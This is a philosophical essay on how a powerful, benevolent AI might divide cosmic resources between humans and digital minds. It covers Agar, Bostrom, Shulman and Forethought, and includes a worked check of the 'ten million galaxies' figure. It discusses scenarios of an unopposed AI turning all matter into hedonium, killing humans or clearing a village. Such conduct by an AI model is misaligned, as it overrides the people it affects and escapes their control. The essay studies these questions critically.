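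Agar has a better answer to Buchanan's complaint that nobody can describe a higher moral status. If the status depends on a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity could not properly understand it, because really understanding a superior form of reasoning would presumably require being able to do some of it. Somebody who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic, can work through the main steps of the proof. Agar concludes that we should defer to sincere beings who are cleverer than we are, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1.

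An AI that wanted the villagers' valley would have a conflict of interest in judging whether it had a higher moral status than they did. On Agar's account, the villagers could never fully follow the explanation of why the digital minds outrank them, whereas a student can learn enough mathematics to check a mathematical proof. The villagers would therefore have no good way to tell a true explanation from a lie, or from an honest mistake by a mind that favours its own kind.

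### Agar's argument against creating our superiors

Agar calls beings with a higher moral status "post-persons" and assumes that they would treat humans exactly as humans deserve, which makes his argument especially relevant to a benevolent AI. He worries that what humans deserve would change once post-persons existed.

Agar says that, at present, we may sometimes sacrifice a few people in a supreme emergency. For example, it could be right to sacrifice some workers at a nuclear power plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town. But we may not kill a person in a medical experiment, even if the research would bring enormous benefits. He calls the chance to gain such benefits a supreme opportunity.

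If our ability to reason protects us from such experiments, we would still be protected after post-persons arrived. But we would lose that protection if it depends on nobody affected having a higher status than ours. Agar thinks it probably does depend on our rank, because we feed carrots to rabbits and perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to treat human diseases. Post-persons might have good reason to experiment on humans, since our similarity to them could make us useful models of their illnesses. They might also find better uses for the matter in our brains and bodies.

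*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version of the worry. Adults do not let young children vote in political systems that the children cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation than we are might likewise be entitled to run a political system that excludes us.

Agar doubts that we would get enough in return. Researchers have used monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but people would object fiercely if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. Post-persons might likewise attend to our needs only after meeting all of their own.

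Agar says that once post-persons exist, a human whom they justifiably sacrifice has a complaint against whoever created them, but not against the post-persons themselves. He compares this to people who go hungry because climate change has made food scarce. If the authorities fairly ration what is left, the hungry should blame the earlier choices that caused the shortage. He thinks that because we have no duty to create post-persons, we should avoid even a moderate risk of doing so.

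Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that the monkeys are a poor guide because humans often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. We would need to know how monkeys would fare if humans treated them only in justified ways, which might include compensating them for any harm.

Douglas also thinks that creating post-persons might be worth the harm to us, even without compensation. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with every sentient animal except persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer would be wrong to add them. Similarly, the lives of post-persons might be good enough to outweigh the harm to us, and humans who became post-persons might benefit too. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal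 moral status*, Douglas (2013) adds that even if ordinary humans lost some of their immunity to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not be worse.

Douglas objects that Agar considers only those who remain ordinary persons. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) makes a similar charge, but grants that post-persons are possible. The charge is fair if Agar means that a world with post-persons would be worse from every point of view. It is less convincing if he means only that we may refuse to create them. Humans, like the animals, have something to lose, while the observer does not, and nobody is wronged if post-persons never exist. A total utilitarian won't accept this defence, because on that view the loss of post-persons' happiness counts even if nobody suffers it.

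Agar's advice might apply to building the Friendly AI itself, since an agent far more capable than any human could be the first post-person. Designers might avoid creating one by building an AI that feels nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a mind could be highly intelligent without experiences, and what moral status such a mind would have. An AI of this kind might have no claim of its own to the river but still decide who gets it.

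### Minds that are alike and minds that are greater

Some people would deny that digital minds could ever have claims like ours, because they run on computers or because somebody made them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer them with two principles:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons.
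- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways.

In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that what a mind runs on has no more moral importance in itself than skin colour. They also argue that how a being came into existence doesn't affect its moral status, and point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same status as any other child. Neither principle implies that computers can be conscious.

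Suppose the AI scans a villager's brain and runs a faithful, conscious copy of her in the plant. Under these principles, she and her copy have the same moral status, so neither can claim the river on the grounds that she is flesh and blood or that her hardware was carefully designed.

But the principles apply only to minds that are alike, so they do not settle whether a mind with thoughts or feelings that no human could have would count for five times as much as the villager, the same, or less. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay, discusses a related principle that many moral theorists accept. Under this principle, a being deserves "at least equal rights" if it can consciously reason about what to do as well as humans can, or better. The words "at least" allow for a superior being to deserve more.

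Suppose the villager's faithful copy runs a thousand times faster than she does, so that one second on the clock is about 17 minutes for the copy. Both have a headache that will last an hour by the clock. If subjective time is what counts, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose, relieving the copy would be far more urgent, but only because it would suffer for longer, not because it had a higher status.

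### Favouring our own kind

Humans might admit that digital minds have equal or even higher status and still claim the right to put humans first. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this claim would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

The comparison with racism is most damaging if the only reason for favouring humans is that they are human. If a villager and a digital mind are alike in every other way, preferring the villager for her species looks very much like preferring somebody for their race. McMahan also doubts that species membership explains our moral status, since most people think human embryos lack that status. He finds it odd that we might need a biologist to tell us whether someone is our moral equal. If species did matter, supra-persons might turn out to be a separate species with privileges of their own.

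Shulman and Bostrom accept that treating very different minds differently need not be unfair, and some digital minds may differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat. But this does not justify treating a mind worse when the differences give it a higher status.

People can also favour someone without believing that others matter less. A father who feeds his own daughter first doesn't think the neighbours' children have a lower status. Racial supremacists did think their victims had a lower status, and used that belief to justify owning them. The father's love for his daughter doesn't entitle him to steal the neighbours' food. On this model, the villagers could refuse to give up their river, but they could not raid the plant for its power.

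Still, calling favoritism loyalty does not justify it. A government that kept all the medicine for one race could also say that it was looking after its own. To justify favoring each other, the villagers need real ties, such as a shared life or mutual promises, and people may come to have such ties with digital minds too.

Shulman and Bostrom also mention a defence based on power. Some theories derive rights from terms that self-interested parties would agree to. Under these theories, humans might be entitled to a large share of resources if they were much stronger than digital minds. In the valley, the AI is the stronger party, so the same theories might leave the villagers with almost nothing.

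Shulman and Bostrom cite a 2006 work by the philosopher Bernard Williams for the view that a species may favour its own members. Williams imagined fair-minded, benevolent aliens who conclude that our part of the universe will never get better until they remove us. He thought the only question left for us would be which side we were on. Loyalty to our own species may well be a good enough reason for humans to resist, but a Friendly AI doesn't share that reason because it isn't human.

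The AI might even have a special reason to favour the minds in the plant over the villagers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to another child exactly like her, and that the creators of a digital mind may have similar duties to it. If the AI made the minds in the plant, it may owe them the kind of care that parents owe their children, which it wouldn't owe the villagers because it didn't make them.

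## Reserving a share of resources for weaker beings

Even an AI that owed more to the minds in the plant than to the villagers would not have to give those minds everything. It could leave the villagers their valley and put the rest of the universe to whatever use it judged best. Bostrom considered such a division in "Choosing the criteria for choosing", a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) about what final goal designers should give an AI that might come to control everything.

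### An AI that does what is right

CEV would have the AI do what humanity would want on reflection, which could turn out badly if people are not very nice even after reflecting. Bostrom therefore considers a different goal, which he calls moral rightness, where the AI does whatever is morally right. The designers would not have to specify what that is, because the AI would work it out, presumably better than philosophers have. If it concluded that there were no moral truths, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

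Building an AI that aims at moral rightness has some appeal for the weak, because it would give goats whatever weight they deserve. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), goats and digital minds depend on human goodwill, and Bostrom warns that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, a group of ungenerous people could block any protection for them.

What is right might be terrible for us. Bostrom asks what would happen if the AI knew that hedonistic consequentialism was true. This is much the same pleasure-maximising theory that Muehlhauser and Helm gave their genie. The AI might then turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best design for that, so we would probably all die. The minds in the plant would probably die too if they used any of their power for something other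 than producing pleasure, such as playing chess or remembering their friends.

Bostrom also considers a less demanding goal, moral permissibility. The AI would choose a morally permissible act that humanity's CEV would prefer. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, many acts are permissible, so the AI can follow people's wishes and let the villagers stay. But if only the best act is permissible, as hedonistic consequentialism implies, the AI still makes hedonium.

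As a safeguard, his wording of this goal has the AI shut itself down if its creators acted impermissibly in building it. This would help if it is wrong to build a machine that might kill everyone for the greater good, but not in the case that worries him, because a hedonistic consequentialist would say that the creators did the right thing.

### Keeping one galaxy

As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that the AI turn almost everything into hedonium (matter arranged to produce pleasure) but preserve a small part of the universe, say the Milky Way, for humans and animals. The AI would still have a hundred billion other galaxies to convert. Humans could build civilisations lasting billions of years in their own galaxy, so they would lose far less than if the AI took everything.

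He says he would be inclined to prefer this. He accepts that anyone who prefers it does not put acting permissibly above everything else, since the preserve is wrong if the theory is true. But he thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He pictures Bostrom writing the last bit of code and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The two futures differ only in the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies doesn't affect the choice. If Bostrom chooses the preserve, the Milky Way might hold 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. If the theory is true, this would be vastly worse than every other wrong anyone has committed on Earth. In a footnote, Häggström compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven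 billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and denies only that it fits with giving morality great weight.

This seems to be a sound objection to a total utilitarian who chooses the preserve. If the universe could support 10^58 digital people, as estimated earlier, one galaxy out of a hundred billion could support about 10^47 of them, and one star about 10^36. For a total utilitarian, reserving even the Sun alone would be an enormous loss.

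In *Superintelligence 24*, a member of an online reading group on the book replied to Häggström that it was inhuman to refuse one galaxy to people who had just filled more than 99.9 per cent of the universe with good things. The commenter added that if the universe is infinite, no finite preserve changes the total. Another commenter asked whether any finite action would matter by that logic. None would, including filling a hundred billion galaxies with pleasure. The first commenter also appealed to moral uncertainty and to bargaining, which are better reasons, but they don't apply to a programmer who knows which theory is true and can simply choose.

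### Ten million galaxies for humans

Shulman and Bostrom later put the idea in terms of percentages. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100 per cent of resources;
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent;
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom say that for a total utilitarian, giving humans 0.01 per cent of resources and digital minds the rest is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, they say, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. If there are a hundred billion galaxies to divide, humans would get ten million, which is far more generous than offering them only the Milky Way.

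The 90 per cent figure comes without a calculation, but it is easy to test. Assume that human benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If total resources are 10^x times what humanity uses today, getting all of them would add x units of benefit. A share of 0.01 per cent is smaller by four factors of ten, so it would add x − 4 units. Humans would therefore keep (x − 4)/x of the benefit, which reaches 90 per cent only when x = 40, meaning that total resources are 10^40 times what humanity uses today.

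Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26, so the Sun's whole output is roughly 10^13 times what we use. Allowing a hundred billion stars like the Sun to a galaxy gives these rough figures:

| Total energy to divide | Multiple of present use | Benefit kept by a 0.01% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Sun | 10^13 | 69% |
| The Milky Way | 10^24 | 83% |
| A hundred billion galaxies | 10^35 | 89% |
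| A hundred thousand times more again | 10^40 | 90% |

So on this assumption the claim is about right if the AI can reach nearly the whole universe, and too optimistic if it stays in one galaxy. (Bostrom's original preserve, one galaxy out of a hundred billion, keeps 69 per cent.)

The share does much better if human benefit levels off. Suppose the benefit is 1 − 1/R, where R is humanity's resources as a multiple of today's. The benefit is then zero today and approaches 1 as R grows. Ten times our present resources gives a benefit of 0.9. The share reaches that size when total resources are only 100,000 times today's, or x = 5, and the Sun alone provides about a hundred million times that amount.

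Some people would hate the deal, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, points out that people can coherently have selfish wishes that never level off. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. For such a person, C is 0.01 per cent as good as A. The same is true for anyone who thinks more happy humans are always better.

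Humans could also use up the share by having children. Ten million galaxies contain about 10^18 stars. If eight billion people doubled their number every fifty years, and distance were no obstacle, there would be eight billion people for every star after about 3,000 years. The 90 per cent therefore depends on humans limiting their numbers at some point, as the AI would also have to ask digital minds to do.

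### How large a share, and for whom

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three minimum levels, and say that the case for each is plausible but weaker than for the one before:

- everybody gets at least a fantastically good life;
- everybody gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe;
- humanity as it now exists controls a significant fraction, for example 10 per cent.

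A quadrillionth of all resources still gives each person about ten million stars. Eight billion people would together get 0.0008 per cent, less than a tenth of what humans get under C. Reserving ten per cent would set aside a thousand times more than C does, and a total utilitarian would consider that a significant loss. Bostrom and Shulman also say that nonhuman animals should get help, and that past generations should very plausibly get some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation.

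The personal minimum matters to the villagers because C fixes only the total that humans get. An AI could satisfy C and still clear the valley, kill all three hundred people in it, and give ten million galaxies to everyone else. Hong's rule for groups had the same gap.

Even the personal minimum might not save the valley, because the AI could offer each villager ten million stars and then take the river. Many people would be delighted with that trade, but a villager who wants to grow old where she was born would not be. To protect her, the share has to include what she already holds. The AI would give up only a tiny fraction of its resources, since the whole Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Bostrom and Shulman note that, on total views, it does not matter where or when good things happen, so whatever influence those views get could mostly go to faraway galaxies in the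 distant future. The AI could build there and leave the valley alone.

### Moral uncertainty

An AI might reserve a share of resources for weaker beings because it is unsure which moral theory is true. How much this helps them depends heavily on how the AI handles that uncertainty.

An AI might be 99 per cent confident that only people now alive matter, and give total utilitarianism the remaining 1 per cent. If total utilitarianism is true, choosing C over B loses 0.01 per cent of 10^58 lives, which is 10^54. If the human-centred view is true, choosing B over C loses eight billion lives. Multiplying each loss by the probability of its theory gives an expected loss of 10^52 lives for choosing C and about 8 × 10^9 for choosing B. The AI would therefore choose B and give everything to the super-beneficiaries, because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly false.

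One could object that the value of a life under one theory cannot be converted at a fixed rate into the value of a life under another. The AI could instead divide the resources among the theories in proportion to their probabilities and use each share according to its theory, in which case humans would get nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom, who cite work by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord on uncertainty about population ethics, recognise that different methods lead to very different results. They find it more plausible that the AI should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if it thinks that all the resources would probably do more good elsewhere. That judgement is reasonable, but the popular rule of multiplying by probabilities gives the opposite answer here.

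### Moral trade

In a moral trade, people exchange things because at least one of them thinks the exchange makes the world better. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

The essay applies this to dividing up the galaxies. If most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a small group wants a total utilitarian one, the majority could take the Milky Way and the total utilitarians could take the rest. Each side would get nearly all it could hope for, because the majority needs only a small amount of resources to satisfy its wishes. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving at least a small fraction of resources to views that are this easy to satisfy, since doing so could leave nearly all of the cosmos's resources for other uses.

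Dividing resources achieves much less when both sides always want more. An AI that wants hedonium and a movement that wants the universe full of friendly, talkative digital minds would each regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted. They can split the universe, but no division gives both nearly everything they want. According to the essay, some combined good, such as beings who are both blissful and wise, might satisfy two such views, but this is unlikely if each view demands something very particular. The humanlike minds in the plant may therefore be harder to accommodate than the villagers.

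Giving different groups separate galaxies does not solve the problem for people who care about what happens in all of them. One commenter in *Superintelligence 24* imagines a community that values noble struggle and has more suffering than happiness. Someone who thinks suffering matters most would object to that community wherever it was.

Moral trade could also protect beings who have nothing to offer. For example, someone who loves goats could give up a few stars in return for others leaving the goats' plateau alone. Bostrom suggests that even if humanity's CEV gave outsiders no direct protection, people who cared about them might trade some of their own resources for it.

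Readers took up these questions again in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited questions and criticism on the essay series that includes Forethought's. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures have recognisably human values, with the view that they must be radically different from humanity today, and raises the possibility that the two sides could trade. Trade seems easy if people who want humanity forever simply see nothing they care about in other minds' galaxies. But if they cannot accept a universe in which AIs make the important decisions, receiving even ten million galaxies would not satisfy them.

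### Avoiding a fight

Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries are about equally strong, and the winner of a war between them would take everything. If they fight, each side has a 50 per cent chance of its favourite outcome and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. Option C instead gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the total utilitarian side would then be certain to get 99.99 per cent of what it wants, and the human side 90 per cent. Even before counting what a war would destroy, humans should prefer this split unless they have at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, and total utilitarians should prefer it unless they have at least a 99.99 per cent chance.

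The best answer to Häggström is that giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources can be worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the rest by more than a ten-thousandth. The size of the fraction matters to this argument, although it would not by itself excuse the loss of 10^54 lives.

The same reasoning applies before anybody builds the AI. Bostrom says that if the morally best proposal demands too much to have a chance, it may be morally better to promote a nearly as good one that people might accept. He adds that its supporters need not deceive anyone, since they can openly call it the best available compromise.

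Bargaining can also be dangerous, because a group that can win galaxies by making trouble has a reason to threaten it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her. If people sometimes carry out such threats, and bad things count for more than good ones, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying them out could wipe out most of the future's value. A human galaxy in which somebody could torture digital minds would be an ideal base for such threats. So it makes sense that Shulman and Bostrom want measures against creating extremely bad lives to be an important part of any compromise, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

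### An AI that is certain and unopposed

An AI might reserve resources for humans because it is morally uncertain, wants to avoid conflict or benefits from trade. None of these reasons applies to an AI that is certain of total utilitarianism and that nobody can resist. It has no moral doubts to hedge against. It would win any fight, so it gains nothing by avoiding one, and it can take anything humans could offer in trade.

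A Friendly AI might reserve some resources for weaker beings to keep a promise that its designers made for it. The commenter who answered Häggström suggests that people are more likely to succeed in building a Friendly AI if they expect it to leave them some resources. But once the AI exists, keeping the promise can't make its creation more likely. The AI would keep the promise only if its designers had built it to honour such bargains, or if some later benefit depended on its reputation.

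The villagers might still have a claim of justice. Whoever launches the first superintelligence exposes everyone else to an enormous risk, and Bostrom argues that the people exposed are entitled to compensation. He thinks they are owed so much that the only way to compensate them is to give everyone a stake in the outcome if things go well. The villagers' claim to this stake doesn't depend on their power or on anybody's doubts. But a total utilitarian AI would reject the claim, because under total utilitarianism a debt matters only for its consequences.

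The arguments for reserving a share mainly support designers building it into the AI, and not every benevolent AI would work it out for itself. The designers *are* uncertain about ethics and do need other people's cooperation, so the arguments from uncertainty, trade and avoiding conflict all apply to them. An AI with the share among its basic goals would respect it even when it could take everything, whereas an AI whose only basic goal was the greatest total welfare would respect it only while doing so served that goal.

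Doubt may last longer than this suggests, since a superintelligence could think about ethics for a very long time and still be unsure, but its power over us is more likely to last. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly dwarf one without it, and that once it had overwhelming military dominance, it could easily coerce the other. If humans are going to strike a bargain, they should do it early. Another reason to bargain early, according to Forethought's essay, is that people who are not yet rich may be satisfied with a modest amount, while those who are already very rich may want more and more of whatever is left.

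### Keeping the share for a very long time

Under C, digital minds would eventually far outnumber humans, and many might die for lack of the power that humans kept. The humans' share would need protection from digital minds' votes and arguments as well as their weapons.

Such a reserve would also require institutions far more stable than any that humans have had. A note in the book containing *Choosing the criteria for choosing* credits Shulman with this point and supposes that events in the digital world happen a thousand times faster than outside. A human with fifty years left would then need digital politics to stay stable for 50,000 years. Even if the chance of catastrophe in each of those years were only 0.01 per cent, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 0.7 per cent.

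Bostrom and Shulman think AI could provide such institutions. They describe "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently, which could protect a minority's rights. Two parties who distrust each other might build one together, but this fails if one can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated party could inspect it. Humans would be the less sophisticated party, and they might not be able to design a bot capable enough for the job.

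*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* questions whether humans could secure such a compromise. It argues that the compromise does not need super-beneficiaries, since an AI that wanted only paperclips should also be very happy with 99.99 per cent of the universe, and humans would do just as well. But the parties lack a way to make the deal and know that the other side will keep it. The comment suggests that people may cooperate partly because our ancestors lived without large differences in power, and points out that humans have a poor record with animals that have something we want, such as a forest or their own flesh.

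This is a strong objection to relying on the AI's good manners, but it is less worrying for an AI with the right goals. As the author says, people who protect animals mostly do so because they care about them, not because they expect anything in return. Protection for weaker beings would then depend on making the AI care about them.

### Building minds that agree

Shulman and Bostrom propose doing this on a large scale. Humans could create a supermajority of digital minds that have very good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and would design the next generation to want the same.

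They defend the outcome by comparing it with the common view that a society may support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison works best while everyone else has enough. Supporting these minorities does not keep 10^54 others from living, as the reserved share would. But most of those others would be minds that nobody had yet created, and anyone who denies that failing to create them wrongs them can accept the comparison.

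The method raises a further problem. Parents pass on values by teaching and example, but many people would object if parents engineered their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom offer two reasons why digital minds may be different. First, a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind preferences of some kind. Second, an engineered child might suffer from a conflict between the engineered wish to obey and the rest of her character, such as terrible guilt about disappointing her parents. Programmers might be able to avoid that by making a mind more unified, or by adding only a light concern for humans that leaves it free to live its own life.

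Programmers have to choose some preferences, but that does not show that they may choose the ones that suit themselves. Parents have to send their daughter to some school, but they may not pick one that trains her to be their servant. The point about inner conflict is better, because it identifies a harm and a way to prevent it. However, a perfectly contented servant would also meet this standard, which is an uncomfortable implication.

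Bostrom and Shulman see this danger. In the *Propositions*, they say that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, but that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, particularly when someone has engineered the consent. They would try not to create a mind that would probably suffer, even one built to be glad to exist. By that standard, digital minds' support for the human share cannot show that the share is fair, since minds built to support an unfair share would support it just as warmly. Their support can at most spare them the frustration of living under rules they hate. Whether the share is fair depends on how good their lives are and how much they lose because of it.

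Bostrom and Shulman warn that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Creating a supermajority to protect human privileges is a clear example of what worries them, and humans who did this would find it hard to explain why nobody else may.

The *Comment* argues that words such as "consent" and "exploited" fit designed minds badly, because we developed them for creatures that evolved to hate living under a tyrant. It compares people who choose what a mind will want to the environment in which a species evolved, more than to a king. It gives the example of a political campaign that trains AIs to argue for its candidate online. After he loses, the AIs carry on arguing, and stopping them might feel to them as suffocation feels to us. The problem is that their makers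 gave them a desire that nobody now wants them to act on, not that anyone is forcing them to work against their will.

The guardians of a human share could end up in the same position. Suppose that in a million years the last humans have happily moved into digital form and no longer want any of their ten million galaxies, while trillions of other minds are short of power. Guardians who wanted strongly enough to defend the share would leave those galaxies unused. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making permanent choices early, particularly ones that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. But guardians who are able to change their minds about defending the share might do so while humans still need it.
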